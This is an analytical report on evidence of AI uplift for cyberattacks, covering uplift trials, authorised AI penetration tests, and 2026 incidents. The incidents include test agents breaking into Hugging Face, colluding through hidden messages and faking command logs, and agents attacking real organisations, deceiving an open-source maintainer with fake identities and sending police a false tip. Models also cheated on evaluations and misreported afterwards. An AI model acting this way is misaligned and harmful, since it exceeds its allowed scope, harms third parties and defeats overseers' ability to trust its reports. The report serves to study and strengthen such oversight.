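In both the Hack The Box contest and RAND's trial, weaker participants gained more in success rate. The results conflict only on speed. In the contest, the strongest teams gained the most speed, with a figure of 4.1 for the top 5% and 1.4 for all teams. In RAND's trial, novices seemed to gain more speed than technical participants, with figures of 2.2 and 1.4.

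RAND's trial provides little evidence about experts because it covered attackers below expert level. Its technical participants may have been closer to the middle of the contest's ranking than to its top 5%. Hack The Box did not measure the teams' skill before the contest and sorted them by final rank, which AI could have raised. An average team with a very good agent might have finished in the top 5% and counted as "elite". If so, part of the 4.1-fold speed-up would reflect good agents and not how much experts gain from AI.

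*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026), a study of reverse engineering, avoids this problem. The researchers recruited 24 novices and 24 experts and gave each person two programs to analyse, one of them, chosen at random, with AI help. They graded each participant's written explanation from 0 to 8 and divided the score by the time taken. With AI, the novices' rate rose by about 98%, from about 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, and was no longer clearly different from the experts' rate. The experts gained little, and the models' false statements sometimes misled them when they were looking for vulnerabilities.

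This is better evidence than RAND's comparison of skill levels or the contest's. The gain among novices was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.03). But measuring points per minute favors people who stop early. Someone who earns 2 points in 20 minutes has a higher rate than someone who earns 5 in 70 minutes, despite understanding less. The participants were also explaining programs, not attacking anything, and they used models from the time of GPT-4o, much weaker than current ones.

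Skill with AI seems to matter separately from skill in security. In the contest that Tang and colleagues studied, 64% of the people who knew little about security but had used AI a lot for security challenges reached intermediate or high scores. Of those who lacked both kinds of experience, 85% solved one challenge or none. The groups were small, and the researchers measured AI experience by asking how many security challenges people had solved with AI, which partly reflects security skill. Still, a trial that sorts people only by their knowledge of security may group together people with very different levels of AI skill.

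Novices gain more successes and experts more speed because an expert who would succeed anyway can only save time, while a novice who would otherwise fail can succeed. A more capable agent widens this difference. If an agent alone solves a task 90% of the time, handing it the task adds about 85 percentage points for someone who would otherwise succeed 5% of the time, but only about 10 for someone who would succeed 80% of the time. Experts could still gain more on tasks that agents can't finish, where somebody has to notice that the agent is on the wrong track. In the university contest, human teams did better than agents at reverse engineering, but not in the other categories.

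Real beginners may behave differently from volunteers given AI and a task. Hughes, Collier and Thomas studied 97,895 threads from cybercrime forums and, according to CoinGeek's *AI tools used for spam, not cybercrime*, found that AI coding tools mostly served people who could already program. Less skilled users tended to rely on ready-made scripts, which worked well enough. For them, AI has to be better than an existing free tool, which is a harder comparison than the one in most trials. The researchers were describing early adoption, however, and agents that run a whole attack may change what beginners find convenient.

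Defenders can also gain from AI, which experiments that test only attackers don't measure. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri, 2025) tested 58 people on defensive work. With AI, the 34 who sorted phishing emails raised fewer false alarms, and the 24 who looked for intrusions missed fewer of them. Both samples are small, and spotting an intrusion in a study is easier than stopping one in progress. Still, the number of additional attacks that would succeed can't be estimated from attackers' uplift alone, because defenders may be using the same models.

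## AI agents on live systems: authorised tests and accidental break-ins

In the experiments described so far, people or agents mostly attacked targets that an evaluator had built or chosen for the purpose. Live systems instead have weaknesses that real staff left by accident. Sometimes an owner invites researchers to attack a live system. Several times in 2026, however, agents that were supposed to be taking a test attacked organisations that had not given permission.

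### Ten professionals and ARTEMIS on a university network

Penetration testers attack their clients' systems with permission and report the weaknesses they find. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested ten professionals and several AI agents on the computer science network of a large research university. The network has about 8,000 machines, and the university checks it for known flaws every month. Everyone had an ordinary student account, so the test was partly an assumed breach. The professionals worked for up to ten hours and received $2,000 each.

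The researchers tested six existing agents and two versions of ARTEMIS, a scaffold they had built. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns tasks to sub-agents, and a separate module checks each finding before submission. Up to eight sub-agents worked at the same time. One version used GPT-5 throughout, and the other used a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers scored only its work from the first ten.

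Each flaw earned points for difficulty and for severity:

score = sum over flaws of (difficulty of finding it + difficulty of exploiting it + severity)

Severity ranged from 1 point for a minor finding to 8 for a critical one. If someone showed that a flaw existed but did not exploit it, the middle term became a small penalty. The table shows the top three places and all the agents that found anything:

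| Place | Participant | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional | 13 of 13 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 of 11 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional | 8 of 8 | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. Its rank doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, since it would also have come second on severity alone and third on difficulty alone. But each version ran only once, and on the Fudan ranges two models ranked in the opposite order when judged by single runs instead of the average of three.

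Three of the existing agents found nothing. Two of them refused the task, although ARTEMIS used the same models and met no refusals. The third, the Incalmo scaffold, had obtained something of value in 37 of 40 simulated networks, but on the live network, running on GPT-5, it got stuck during reconnaissance.

GPT-5's success rate on a public set of capture-the-flag tasks was 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent. On the university network, it came seventh in ARTEMIS and last in CyAgent. The gap was small on the capture-the-flag tasks, probably because an agent doesn't need good planning or note-taking to solve one small puzzle. CyAgent stopped after less than two hours, and Codex after less than 20 minutes.

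ARTEMIS raised more false alarms than the professionals, eight of whom submitted nothing invalid. It once reported logging in with a default password when the server had sent it back to the login page. False alarms are more of a problem for a defender, who has to investigate each report, than for an intruder. An intruder who tries a password that doesn't work soon finds out, though the attempt creates some extra noise.

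The false alarms also affect the cost comparison. The researchers put a professional's time at $60 an hour, the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS, which came seventh, at about $18, and the mixed version, which came second, at $59. If the agents' costs were spread evenly over time, the first ten hours cost about $30 per valid finding for the GPT-5 version and $66 for the mixed one. The professionals averaged 6.9 valid findings, so ten hours of their time at $60 an hour cost about $87 per valid finding. These figures ignore severity and the time spent on checking. If an engineer paid $60 an hour spent half an hour checking each of the GPT-5 version's 11 reports, the checking would cost $330, more than the $182 for the agent.

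ARTEMIS missed some flaws that people found easily. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through a graphical remote console, but ARTEMIS struggled with the graphical interface and reported minor problems with the console instead. On an older server, the professionals gave up because modern browsers would not open the server's control page, but ARTEMIS broke in without a browser. When the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each at least once. They concluded that it was limited by its ability to recognise weaknesses, not to exploit them. Liu and colleagues' agents also did much better on the Fudan ranges when given details of the weak points.

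The study did not measure stealth, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions that they would normally have blocked. Ten hours is also short for a penetration test, which usually lasts one or two weeks. The result is a reasonable estimate of what agents could do in 2025 on a real network whose defenders did not try to stop them, but the models tested are now more than a year old.

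### The UK institute attacks its own cloud platform

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, had no cloud services. A separate exercise partly fills this gap. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers spent two weeks using AI models to look for weaknesses in the cloud platform its researchers use. They attacked a staging copy with the same design and defences as the real platform but no real data or users. The attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and had to reach things that a researcher should not be able to see.

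The engineers tried three methods. The easiest to set up was having a model read the platform's source code and list the problems. This produced the most reports of "high" or "critical" flaws, but many were less serious than reported or impossible to exploit. Experienced engineers had to sort them, so this method took the most human time overall. In the second method, an autonomous agent attacked the running copy. In the third, a security researcher steered a model and approved each action. The second and third methods both found the same previously unknown misconfiguration.

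Exploiting it required a chain of five steps, after which an ordinary user could reach other users' work and data without any action by the victims. One model found the attack for less than £150 in tokens. The institute's engineers could follow the steps but found them unintuitive, and they thought a routine review would probably have missed the attack.

Nobody had planted this path, and the platform belonged to a security-conscious organisation, so the finding is stronger evidence than another completed range would be. It is still only one success, and it started from an assumed breach, so a real attacker would first have had to get a researcher's access. AISI did not report how many attempts failed, so the £150 is not a cost per success, but the whole project used less than £1,000 of tokens, so the cost would still be low with failures included.

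The exercise also tested whether security products could detect the autonomous agent. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system detected some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain other users' credentials. A company's chance of catching such an agent may therefore depend heavily on which product it uses.

The UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre has run a similar case study with AISI. In both exercises, defenders used the AI, and AISI fixed the flaws it found. An intruder could have run the same attack for the same £150, so whoever looks for the flaws first has the advantage.

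### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account of the break-in. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of agents' runs and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

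On 8 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 flaws in real software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave messages for others, and about 1,200 agents eventually used it.

Many of the agents that started looking for a way to cheat had been given impossible tasks, because some of the vulnerabilities in the benchmark turn out not to be exploitable. Within hours they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which would have let them produce the right answer to any task. They did not do so because they had read that a second model checks how each agent got its flag. Wang and colleagues had described such a check, but METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented it, so submitting generated flags would have worked.

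The agents tried instead to find out how the scoring worked. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and the others began looking on Hugging Face for more information about the scorer. By the afternoon of 11 July they could run their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and they then moved from machine to machine. About 700 agents took part before Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

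These agents got into a real company, extended their access and kept the operation going for days. No human directed the attack or gave them a target. They divided up the work, and to gather information for the rest, some took risks that would probably make them fail their own tasks. METR concluded that the agents reached milestones that a single agent probably could not have. But it also found duplicated effort and conflicts, and the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer, so it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped.

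There are reasons not to treat the break-in as a measure of what an ordinary attacker could do. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype not intended for release. Few criminals could run tens of thousands of agents. The agents were also quite lucky with the exposed credentials, although attackers often depend on such luck, and running more agents makes it more likely.

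The investigation also had limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered, and the questions OpenAI agreed with METR did not include the extent of the damage to Hugging Face's security. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. METR's researchers could not query the main model, and they relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. The report is good evidence of how the attacking agents organised the attack, but much weaker evidence of how far they got.

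### The institute's incident of 28 July

Two weeks later, AISI had an incident of its own. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), it was testing seven models on two cyber ranges, with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters off. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour.

Agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs, taking 19 such actions in all. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public and later agents found and used them, so the difference between the models may be smaller than it looks.

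In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used these to press one maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent files and messages to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

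This is the only evidence so far of models attacking people as well as machines. Cyber ranges leave out attacks on people because they have no real users. The evidence shows that a model can plan and carry out a long deception without being told to deceive anyone, but not that such a deception works, since this one failed. The institute thought that several attacks nearly succeeded, and that human vigilance rather than a technical barrier stopped them.

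### Anthropic's three reports

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations while taking capture-the-flag tests from Irregular. The models had been told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

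In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database containing several hundred rows of its data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used the credentials it collected there to get further into that company's systems. In the third incident, an unreleased model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

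The models needed no advanced skill, because they used weak passwords, exposed login details and similar openings. One model succeeded against only one of 9,000 targets, but it stopped soon afterwards, and an intruder willing to rob anyone needs only one success. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of the report had noticed the intrusion. These cases support Peter Haigh's view that the newest models could perhaps compromise some share of ordinary company networks, although the models came across the three victims by chance, so they are not a representative sample of companies.

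The models reacted differently to signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised the company as real in all four runs and carried on. Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack, but then concluded that it was in a simulation. The unreleased model, the newest of the three, stopped. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging but warns against drawing conclusions from three incidents.

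The first search had covered about 141,000 runs and missed some that also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January, and reported that a much wider scan of about 481 million records had found nothing else as serious. The new case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* (2026), the model accidentally broke its own target, which made the task impossible, and tried eight times to quit but had no way to do so. It eventually looked for other targets, found a stranger's machine and gained administrator access with a password from a file.

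Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covered milder cases, some of them on the websites of US government agencies. The company judged that they had minimal impact. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes them. In the case closest to an intrusion, Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error while using a university's public analysis tool. It found a flaw in the university's server, used it to run commands there and finished its calculations. In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

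The October cases add little about how capable the models are, since the flaw was basic and a false tip takes no hacking skill. They do show that a model can break into a server during ordinary work, without anyone asking for an attack. Reports of incidents like these can't establish how likely such break-ins are, because investigators were looking for break-ins and so described attacks that at least partly succeeded. The reports contain little about how often agents tried to attack real systems and failed.

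### Checking scores against the logs

In both the accidents and the shortcuts that agents take in tests, an agent reaches its goal by a route that the evaluator ruled out or never thought of. AISI had reported in July that every model it checked tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations. AISI counts a shortcut to the goal as cheating if it is out of scope or against the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for five models in 475 runs each, which ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated. The true rates may be higher, because the automatic monitor may have missed some cases.

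AI models have cheated on cybersecurity evaluations by looking up answers online, attacking systems outside the task, probing the evaluation software or guessing. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes a model that faced a wrongly configured test with no solution. It ran code on an outside service and used it to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. This set off an alarm, and AISI said the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

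Asking the models afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Reading their written reasoning doesn't solve it either, because some models wrote almost nothing about the step in question. AISI therefore checks the records of what agents did, with people and an AI monitor reading them together, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. National Law Review's *Frontier Model Evaluations Show They "Cheat"* quotes AISI as saying that, as far as it knows, no undetected cheating affected the results it reports.

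Without such a check, scores can be badly wrong. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cyber tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, and 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. The rate of honest solutions was therefore:

41.5% × (1 − 0.371) ≈ 26.1%

The models' real ability probably lies between the two figures. The higher one counts answers that a model found online as successes, and the lower one counts every cheated task as a failure, although the model might have been able to solve it without cheating.

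The strictest instructions against cheating, which threatened automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more, however, and the cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's own machinery. Kouremetis contrasts these results with earlier audits. In one, CAISI, the centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that tests AI models, searched its past records with a purpose-built tool and found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs from a well-known benchmark. The audits used different models and methods, so the gap may not reflect a rise in cheating. It does suggest that the rate an audit finds depends a lot on how hard the auditors look.

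Checking the logs works only if they are accurate. In the Hugging Face case, METR found at least 96 records, about 7% of those it studied, in which an agent had made it look as though it ran one command when it ran another. All the examples were small trials. But METR's AI classifier missed some falsified records that the researchers knew about, so more careful tampering could have gone unnoticed.

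Cheating can also make a model look weaker than it is. An agent that failed an impossible ExploitGym task scored zero on it, even if it had broken into Hugging Face. That score would be correct under the benchmark's rules but would understate the danger.

### Safer tests that resemble real attacks less

Before its July incident, AISI routinely gave its cyber ranges open internet access so that agents could download tools as a real attacker would. It now requires a specific justification for internet access and is building finer controls into the ranges. It is also adding real-time monitoring that can block an action. In July, the general security team had noticed the problem only afterwards. On 1 October, AISI published an update on these changes and a list of the remaining work.

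Anthropic similarly cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to get out of a test, ends the run and alerts a person. Business Today's *Anthropic resumes Claude testing after real world hacks* reports that the company restarted external cyber tests after about a month's pause and now requires evaluators to use sealed environments.

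The institute also intends to check that its tasks can be solved by the intended route. Tasks that couldn't be solved that way contributed to the Hugging Face incident, the January case with Opus 4.6, and some of AISI's own runs, where an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it had to go beyond the task. This can't be the whole explanation, because some of the institute's agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. A range without a planted path, such as Zero Energy, may have no solution at all, which makes the test realistic but might also push an agent to look outside it. AISI gave the agents on Zero Energy no internet access.

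The new rules make results harder to interpret. A sealed agent lacks help that a real attacker would have, but it also can't look up the answers, so the effect on its score probably differs from test to test. The effect should be small on a range with unpublished flaws, where there is little to look up, and large for any attack that starts with phishing, because a sealed agent has nobody to deceive.

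Live monitoring can also distort an agent's score. Suppose an agent would finish a range in 5 of 10 runs, but the monitor stops two of those five because the agent did something out of bounds. The score is 3 of 10, or 30%, if evaluators count the stopped runs as failures, and 3 of 8, or 38%, if they leave them out. An attacker without a monitor would get 50%. Evaluators can avoid most of the confusion by reporting the stopped runs separately, with how far each had got.

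The authorised tests suggest two ways to keep some of the realism. Lin and colleagues ran their agents on a live network with internet access, but a researcher watched every session and could end it by stopping the agent, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection. They saw no agent go out of scope. AISI had its agents attack a staging copy of a real platform, which contained real mistakes but put nobody's data at risk. Both approaches are hard to use widely. A person can watch one agent for 16 hours, but not the tens of thousands that OpenAI started in July, and few organisations have an exact copy of their systems to spare.

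## Reports of real intrusions that used AI

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had no human attacker behind them. Spies and criminals also use AI to break into networks, and the companies and agencies that detect them sometimes publish their findings. These reports are the only direct evidence of what attackers do with AI outside tests. They cover only the attacks that somebody noticed, and many come from companies that sell AI or security products, so it matters how each source knew that AI was involved.

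### An espionage campaign run largely by Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

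The attackers entered a target into a scaffold they had built, which split the attack into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms doing authorised tests. Claude mapped the networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People chose the targets and made the larger decisions, such as when to start exploiting a weakness, whether to use the stolen passwords and which data to take.

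Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours trying to break into a network, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. At ten minutes of human attention per four hours of Claude's work, one operator could in principle have run 24 such attacks at once.

The 80–90% figure would mean that the attackers accomplished five to ten times as much with the same labour only if Claude's actions had replaced human work one for one. But Anthropic inferred the share from the volume and pace of activity, which peaked at several operations per second, and people would not have done all of it by hand. Older automated tools would have done some of it anyway. The attackers also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information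 as a discovery. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, though the models involved are now more than a year old.

The main weakness of Anthropic's report is that outsiders can't check it. It contains no network addresses, samples of the attackers' code or names of victims that other companies could compare with their own records. MITRE lists the case in its catalogue as *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, but the entry closely follows Anthropic's account, so it is not independent confirmation. MITRE describes the group more cautiously than Anthropic does, as having a "likely China nexus".

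Anthropic also has mixed incentives. The report argues that the abilities the attackers used make Claude crucial for defence, which serves Anthropic's interest in selling Claude. But it is embarrassing for Anthropic to admit that its safeguards let spies use Claude for long enough to get into several organisations. The claim that Claude did much of the work is credible, since Anthropic could read the records of what Claude did. The claim about who gave the instructions is harder to assess.

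### Amazon's case of an unskilled criminal

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes an attacker who seems to have been much less capable. This Russian-speaking individual or small group got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026, or about 15 a day. The firewalls had management pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second login step. AWS saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the firewalls' software.

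The attacker used at least two commercial AI services, one mainly for writing tools and planning attacks and the other for extra help inside particular networks. The attacker once gave an AI service the complete layout of a victim's network, with working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach more machines. In several organisations, the attacker obtained the full database of staff login details. The attacker also targeted backup systems, which is often a preparation for ransomware, but AWS does not report that any followed.

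AWS could see this much because the attacker left the attack plans, the victims' details and the source code on a server that anyone could read. These files are much better evidence than outside guesses, and they also record failures. When the attacker tried anything beyond the simplest automated routes, they mostly failed because the victims had installed the fixes or closed the relevant services. The AI's instructions were technically accurate, but the attacker couldn't adapt them when a network differed from the plan, and usually moved on to an easier victim.

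This resembles RAND's chatbot trial, where AI helped novices most at the start of an attack and nearly everyone got stuck later. The comparison is loose, because the criminal could choose easy targets and had several weeks.

AWS judges that the same operation would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled team. That is probably true of the custom tools, which AWS says would normally suggest a well-resourced development team. It is less clear for the break-ins, since attackers automated password guessing long before language models existed. AWS did not report how many firewalls the attacker tried, or how many a similar criminal without AI would have reached.

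### Google's AI-developed zero-day

In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), criminal groups planned to use it against many victims at once. The exploit bypassed the second login step in a popular program for managing computer systems, but it required a valid password. Google told the program's maker about the flaw and thinks it may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' mistakes probably also hindered the attack.

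Google concluded from the code, with high confidence, that AI had helped the criminals both find the flaw and write the exploit. The code had a textbook layout, many explanatory comments and a severity score that a model had apparently made up. Google had no record of a conversation with a model, and it doesn't believe the criminals used its own model, Gemini.

The evidence that AI wrote the script is stronger than the evidence that AI found the flaw, because a person could have found the flaw and then had a model write the same script. Google bases its argument for AI discovery on the type of flaw, a logic error in which the developer had written an exception that contradicted the security rule. Traditional scanners mostly look for crashes and unsafe handling of data, so they tend to miss logic errors, while language models are good at noticing them. That makes AI discovery plausible, but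 people also find such errors by reading code. Agents found zero-days in several of the tests described earlier, so there is no good reason to doubt that a model could have found this flaw.

Google mostly sees attackers use language models for more mundane tasks, mainly research and troubleshooting. One state-linked group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. Google also examined Android malware that sends Gemini a description of the screen and receives instructions on where to tap.

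*AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by November Google had also found an AI hacking tool in an intrusion in the US aerospace sector. In the same findings, Google described Chinese and North Korean hackers who used AI to analyse stolen information, impersonate recruiters and spread through networks.

### ARTEX and the breaches of autumn 2026

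Many reports from the autumn concern ARTEX, a set of AI agents for testing network security that a Chinese engineer released in the summer of 2026. It has no model of its own and connects to outside ones. The FBI issued an alert about it on 13 November. According to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026), the bureau said that attackers had used the tool since at least August and that some intrusions had gone from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. In one campaign, against South Korean financial institutions, attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people.

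According to the alert, attackers compromised a cloud backup service and then tried to sign in to the accounts of more than 2,250 of its customers. IBTimes UK points out that these were attempts, not confirmed breaches, but The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the campaign "gave access" to more than 2,250 customers.

Something similar may have happened to a finding by CrowdStrike, a US security company, about a Chinese group it calls Vapor Panda. The group used AI agents to attack more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026). The Vanguard USA reports that the group breached about 140 targets in the same 11 days. If both figures are right and count the same things, the group breached about 70% of the organisations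 it attacked, a far higher share than the handful out of 30 in Anthropic's case. The two figures probably count different things.

Amazon observed the agents more directly, using decoy systems that recorded their activity between 3 October and 5 November. It had only moderate confidence that the tool was ARTEX. In the most prominent campaign, the agents stole login keys for commercial AI models, and the attackers used those keys to pay for more searching. Amazon could not verify the successes that the agents reported on other systems, which is a serious limit because Claude had often overstated its findings in 2025.

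The most prominent victims were US government agencies. On 4 December the New York Times, citing US officials, reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using ARTEX to get into several agencies' systems, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI (Khaleej Times, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, 2026). Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*, however, describes the CIA system as an unclassified one for analysing public information, and links ARTEX specifically to the suspected intrusions into an FBI crime database and the Agriculture Department's systems. The FBI's November alert did not connect the tool to any of these breaches, and China denies involvement.

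Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI* reports that experts and officials found it unusual that so many breaches had succeeded in different places at once, and suggested that AI was making entry easier. Their suspicion is reasonable, but Chinese intelligence services have been breaking into US government networks for many years without AI agents, and investigators have not yet established how serious these intrusions were.

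The FBI issued a broader warning on 5 December. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. CISA said in the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The FBI named no victims or culprits, but it did publish 102 network addresses and other traces of ARTEX, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). Organisations can check these against their own logs, which they couldn't do with Anthropic's report.

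Attacks of this kind still need people. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a second-hand summary of the December warning, describes tools that automate everything from reconnaissance to data theft while people pick the targets and supervise. People and AI divided the work similarly in the Claude campaign a year earlier, but the tool here is free and many more people can use it.

### The British figures

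Individual cases don't show whether intrusions in general have become more common. The UK has some of the best regular counts, in the NCSC's annual review, which runs from September to August. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the technology industry's trade association, dates the latest edition to 3 November 2026. The figures for earlier years come from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025):

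| | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of attacks | – | 1,727 | 1,831 |
| Incidents that needed the NCSC's support | – | 429 | 337 |
| Nationally significant incidents | 89 | 204 | 80 |

In Britain, reports rose by 6% in the latest year, but nationally significant incidents fell by 61%. AI models became much better at attacking networks over the same period, but the fall is not good evidence that AI made Britain safer. The totals include attacks with and without AI, and the number of serious incidents varies so much from year to year that it could hide a sizeable effect of AI in either direction.

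A government survey of businesses had similar results. Computer Weekly's *Almost half of UK businesses hit by cyber attacks* (2026) reports that 43% of businesses had suffered a breach or attack in the past year, about the same as the year before. The proportion hit by ransomware fell from 3% to 1%, while the proportion that lost revenue or share value because of an attack rose from 2% to 5%. The survey includes companies that never contact the NCSC, but it misses attacks that companies don't notice.

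In the NCSC's review, 88% of incidents at large organisations began by one of four familiar routes: flaws in internet-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, and exploitation of remote-access services. AI may still have been used in these incidents, because a phishing email written by a language model still counts as phishing. However, techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026) reports that none of the AI use the NCSC observed in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack.

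This matches the NCSC's 2025 forecast that AI would mainly improve existing techniques, and the agency expects the pattern to continue. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, in ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. He attributed this to attackers now being able to find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses at a much larger scale, rather than to new methods of attack.

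The review's figures stop at 31 August. On 24 November the NCSC reported a marked increase since September in attacks using automated tools such as ARTEX, often with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. According to the agency, some of these attacks breached systems and others made services unavailable (*Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, Folha de Pernambuco, 2026). UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* reports only that the NCSC had recorded "several" such incidents, so a large percentage increase could still be small next to 1,831 reports a year.

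Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the NCSC found the attackers got in through default or leaked passwords, badly configured systems and weakly protected connections between programs, not known software flaws. But The New York Times reported that ARTEX typically tries known flaws that the owner hasn't fixed. The two accounts may describe different attackers. In either case, the victims could have fixed these weaknesses beforehand.

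### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports share some problems that better investigation would only partly fix. The cases differ in how the reporter knew about the AI, and in whether anyone counted the failures:

| Case | Evidence of AI use | Targets attacked | Targets breached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, espionage | Its own records of Claude | About 30 organisations | "A handful" |
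| AWS, firewalls | The attacker's files | Not reported | Over 600 devices |
| Google, zero-day | Style of the code | Attack probably prevented | None reported |
| Amazon, ARTEX | Activity on decoy systems | Not reported | Could not verify |

Inferring AI use from code works best on careless attackers, because if an attacker deletes the comments and the made-up severity score, the AI use would probably go unnoticed. As ordinary programmers increasingly write code with AI, signs of AI use in an attack also become weaker evidence that the attack depended on it. An attacker who used AI is not necessarily more capable as a result.

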